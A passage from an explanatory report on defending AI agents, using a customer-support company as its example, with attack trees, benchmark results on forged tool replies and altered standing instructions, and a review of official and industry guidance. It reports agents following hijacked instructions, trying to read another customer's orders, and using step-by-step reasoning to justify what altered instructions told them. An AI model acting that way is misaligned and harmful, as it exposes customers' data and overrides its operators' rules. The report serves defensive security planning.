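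The comparison is also uneven. The attacks through users' requests covered only some of the rules, and many attacks on memory and standing instructions needed a matching request from the user to trigger them. The judge counted an attack as successful if the agent tried to break a rule, even if the attempt failed, so the successes include cases where the model failed but the control around it worked. In one case, an agent tried to read another customer's orders, and the tool refused because the user ID didn't match.

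Zheng and colleagues then added a reminder of the rules to each agent's standing instructions. The attack success rate fell from 20.3% to 4.6% for attacks through users' requests and from 11.1% to 4.4% for attacks through the environment. It fell proportionally less for forged tool replies, from 74% to 45.3%, and for altered standing instructions, from 69% to 43.4%. A reminder takes almost no effort to add and appears worthwhile, but it is weak protection against a compromised tool server or console.

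In all three settings, each of the four models that could run with or without step-by-step reasoning followed altered instructions more often with it. The models often used the reasoning to justify what the altered instructions told them to do. Newer models may do better overall, but this result is a reason not to expect a more capable model to make up for a poorly protected console.

### What official and industry guidance asks for

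CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the six-agency guidance on 1 May. The guidance tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, that rules out the support agent, because it opens customer records. But the agencies also recommend increasing an agent's access and autonomy in stages, which would make little sense if agents could only ever do low-risk tasks.

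One of the agencies' hypothetical examples closely resembles the support company. An agent that sorts support tickets includes a scheduling component from an outside supplier, and the organisation gives it broad access without a careful review. An attacker compromises the component, uses permissions that the system checked only at start-up, and reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend checking permissions at every request, which makes this path through the attack tree harder, and separating the agents, which reduces what an attacker can reach through it.

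OpenAI's guide focuses more on how much harm is possible. It defines an agent's "maximum completed effect" as the most serious outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision is required. If the support agent can send email without approval, that outcome is emailing a customer's record to a stranger. If an employee must approve each message, the agent can still read the record and may be able to disclose it in other ways. OpenAI recommends testing combinations of tools, because access to sensitive data and permission to send messages may each look acceptable alone.

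A company needs OpenAI's ranking of agents by potential harm to help it decide which agent to examine first. It also needs an attack tree, which ranks routes by their cost to the attacker, to help it decide which control to repair. OpenAI sells agents and assumes in its guide that the company will use them. The agencies, however, suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping a process that has little value.

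The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, groups controls by layer: the model, the surrounding system, the harness and the tools. It separates deterministic controls, which code enforces every time, from probabilistic ones, such as a trained filter that catches some attacks. It advises against relying on detection alone and recommends limits outside the model that hostile text can't override. It also acknowledges that permissions expiring after each task are awkward for daily jobs, and that approval prompts people click through may create only "the illusion of oversight".

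The Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit group known for its lists of common software flaws, has published ten risks for agents. The first three are agent goal hijack, tool misuse, and identity and privilege abuse (Giskard, 2025). The rest include supply-chain flaws, memory poisoning and insecure communication between agents. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* explains the accompanying principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only as much autonomy as a safe, bounded task requires. The list is useful for checking an attack tree for missing routes, but it doesn't rank the risks by how little effort they would take to exploit in a particular company, and the management console doesn't appear in any of the ten titles.

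Work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST, the US standards agency, consists mostly of questions and contains no requirements for companies to comply with yet. The questions cover which details an agent's identity should include, whether the identity should last for one task or longer, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. According to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and NIST plans a demonstration project. NIST has released a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis.

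The documents all recommend narrowing access and enforcing limits outside the model, but they offer little evidence of how much these measures reduce successful attacks.

| Recommendation | Recommended by | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Compare an inventory with the agents actually running | Australian Cyber Security Centre | None given |
| Limit access to what the task needs | Australian Cyber Security Centre, OpenAI, Frontier Model Forum | None given |
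| Have a person approve high-impact actions | Australian Cyber Security Centre, OpenAI, Frontier Model Forum | None given for the share of attacks that people catch |
| Write explicit rules for the agent | Australian Cyber Security Centre | Large against users' requests in Risky-Bench, smaller against forged tool replies |
| Track where data came from and enforce rules in code | Frontier Model Forum | CaMeL's tests on AgentDojo |

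This gap matters more for approval and monitoring than for narrow access. Narrow access needs little experimental support, because a token can't expose a mailbox it doesn't grant access to. Approval and monitoring depend on how people behave after a thousand harmless alerts, which only measurement can show. The agencies say reliable validation is "nearly impossible" because today's evaluation methods are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions.

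Their document also lists more than 100 practices without ranking them by cost or effect. Few companies could adopt them all at once. Even a rough attack tree gives a company some basis for choosing which to adopt first.

### When the costs are guesses

Nobody at the support company knows how much an attacker would have to spend to compromise its tool server, so the $4,000 figure is a guess. Such a precise figure can be worse than none if it stops people from thinking about the problem.

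But the company doesn't need precise costs to make most of these decisions. Suppose every estimate in the example could be wrong by up to a factor of two in either direction, with the errors independent and spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The tool server would be the cheapest route in about 51% of cases, planted text in 27%, the stolen token in 14%, the console in 7%, and breaking the model directly in about 0.2%. The company can therefore be very confident that the model isn't its weakest control, even though it can't be confident that the tool server is.

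The attack tree also helps the company decide which estimates are worth paying to improve. The company could pay a tester to spend two days attacking the tool server and two days sending hostile tickets, because the order of those two routes is uncertain and affects what to fix first. In Böhme and Moore's terms, this testing reduces the defender's uncertainty. A better estimate for the model would not change what the company fixes first.

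Leaving a route out of the tree is a more serious error than getting its cost wrong, because it has the same effect on the calculation as giving the route an infinite cost. Schneier recommends handing the tree to someone else to extend, and repeating this over several months if necessary. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners argue that examining components one at a time isn't enough, because failures often come from the way components interact. They recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, which studies how control over a whole system can fail. It can also reveal harm that involves no attacker, which an attack tree leaves out.

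### When attackers take the next route

Fixing the cheapest route often just sends the attacker to the second cheapest. In Schneier's example of a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the safe's owner pays that person enough to raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, the attacker can switch to threats, which cost $60,000, so the last $20,000 of the increase adds no protection.

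Likewise, if the support company raises the cost of attacking its tool server from $4,000 to $11,000, this attacker can switch to planted text and spend only $1,000 more. This is a good reason not to perfect one control while others stay weak. Fixing controls is still worthwhile, because each fix raises the cost of the cheapest attack a little, and attacks stop being profitable once that cost exceeds the gain.

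Some changes affect several routes at once, leaving the attacker no easier route to switch to. If the database released no more than 50 records an hour to any caller, it would limit how many an attacker could take through a flawed tool server, a stolen token or a misled agent. The company should therefore look for steps that many routes share, and for limits close to the data, before it works through the routes one by one. OpenAI similarly recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit.

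An attacker may also move to another company. This protects the support company, even if it does nothing for everyone else, but only until the other companies improve their defenses.

### When the list is incomplete

The method depends on an inventory, and employees use tools that never get listed in it. TechInformed reports a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents in their systems and 65% had experienced an agent-related incident in the previous 12 months. The security vendor Token Security commissioned the survey and benefits if companies worry about unknown agents. The figures also don't show that the unknown agents caused the incidents. Still, even if the true share of enterprises with unknown agents were half that, a typical company couldn't assume its inventory was complete.

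A company can roughly estimate how many unapproved tools it has missed by searching twice in different ways. Suppose a search of OAuth grants finds 30 unapproved tools, a search of network logs finds 24, and 18 appear in both. If the searches are independent, the total is about 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40, a calculation ecologists also use to estimate animal populations. The company has found 36 different tools, so about four are probably still undiscovered. The real number could be much higher, because tools that escape one search may be more likely to escape the other. For example, an agent that runs on an employee's own laptop and uses a saved password may appear in neither the OAuth grants nor the company's logs.

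Banning unlisted tools can make the list less accurate if employees hide what they use. The support company might do better to approve common requests within a day and let staff report tools without being punished. Someone who has connected a personal agent to the customer database is more likely to admit it if the company will help them replace the agent.

Limits on the data also protect against tools that nobody has listed. The database can apply its limit of 50 records an hour to an employee's account whether the employee, the approved support agent or an unknown program sends the request. The company won't know which of them sent the request, but an attacker using the account still gets only 50 records an hour.
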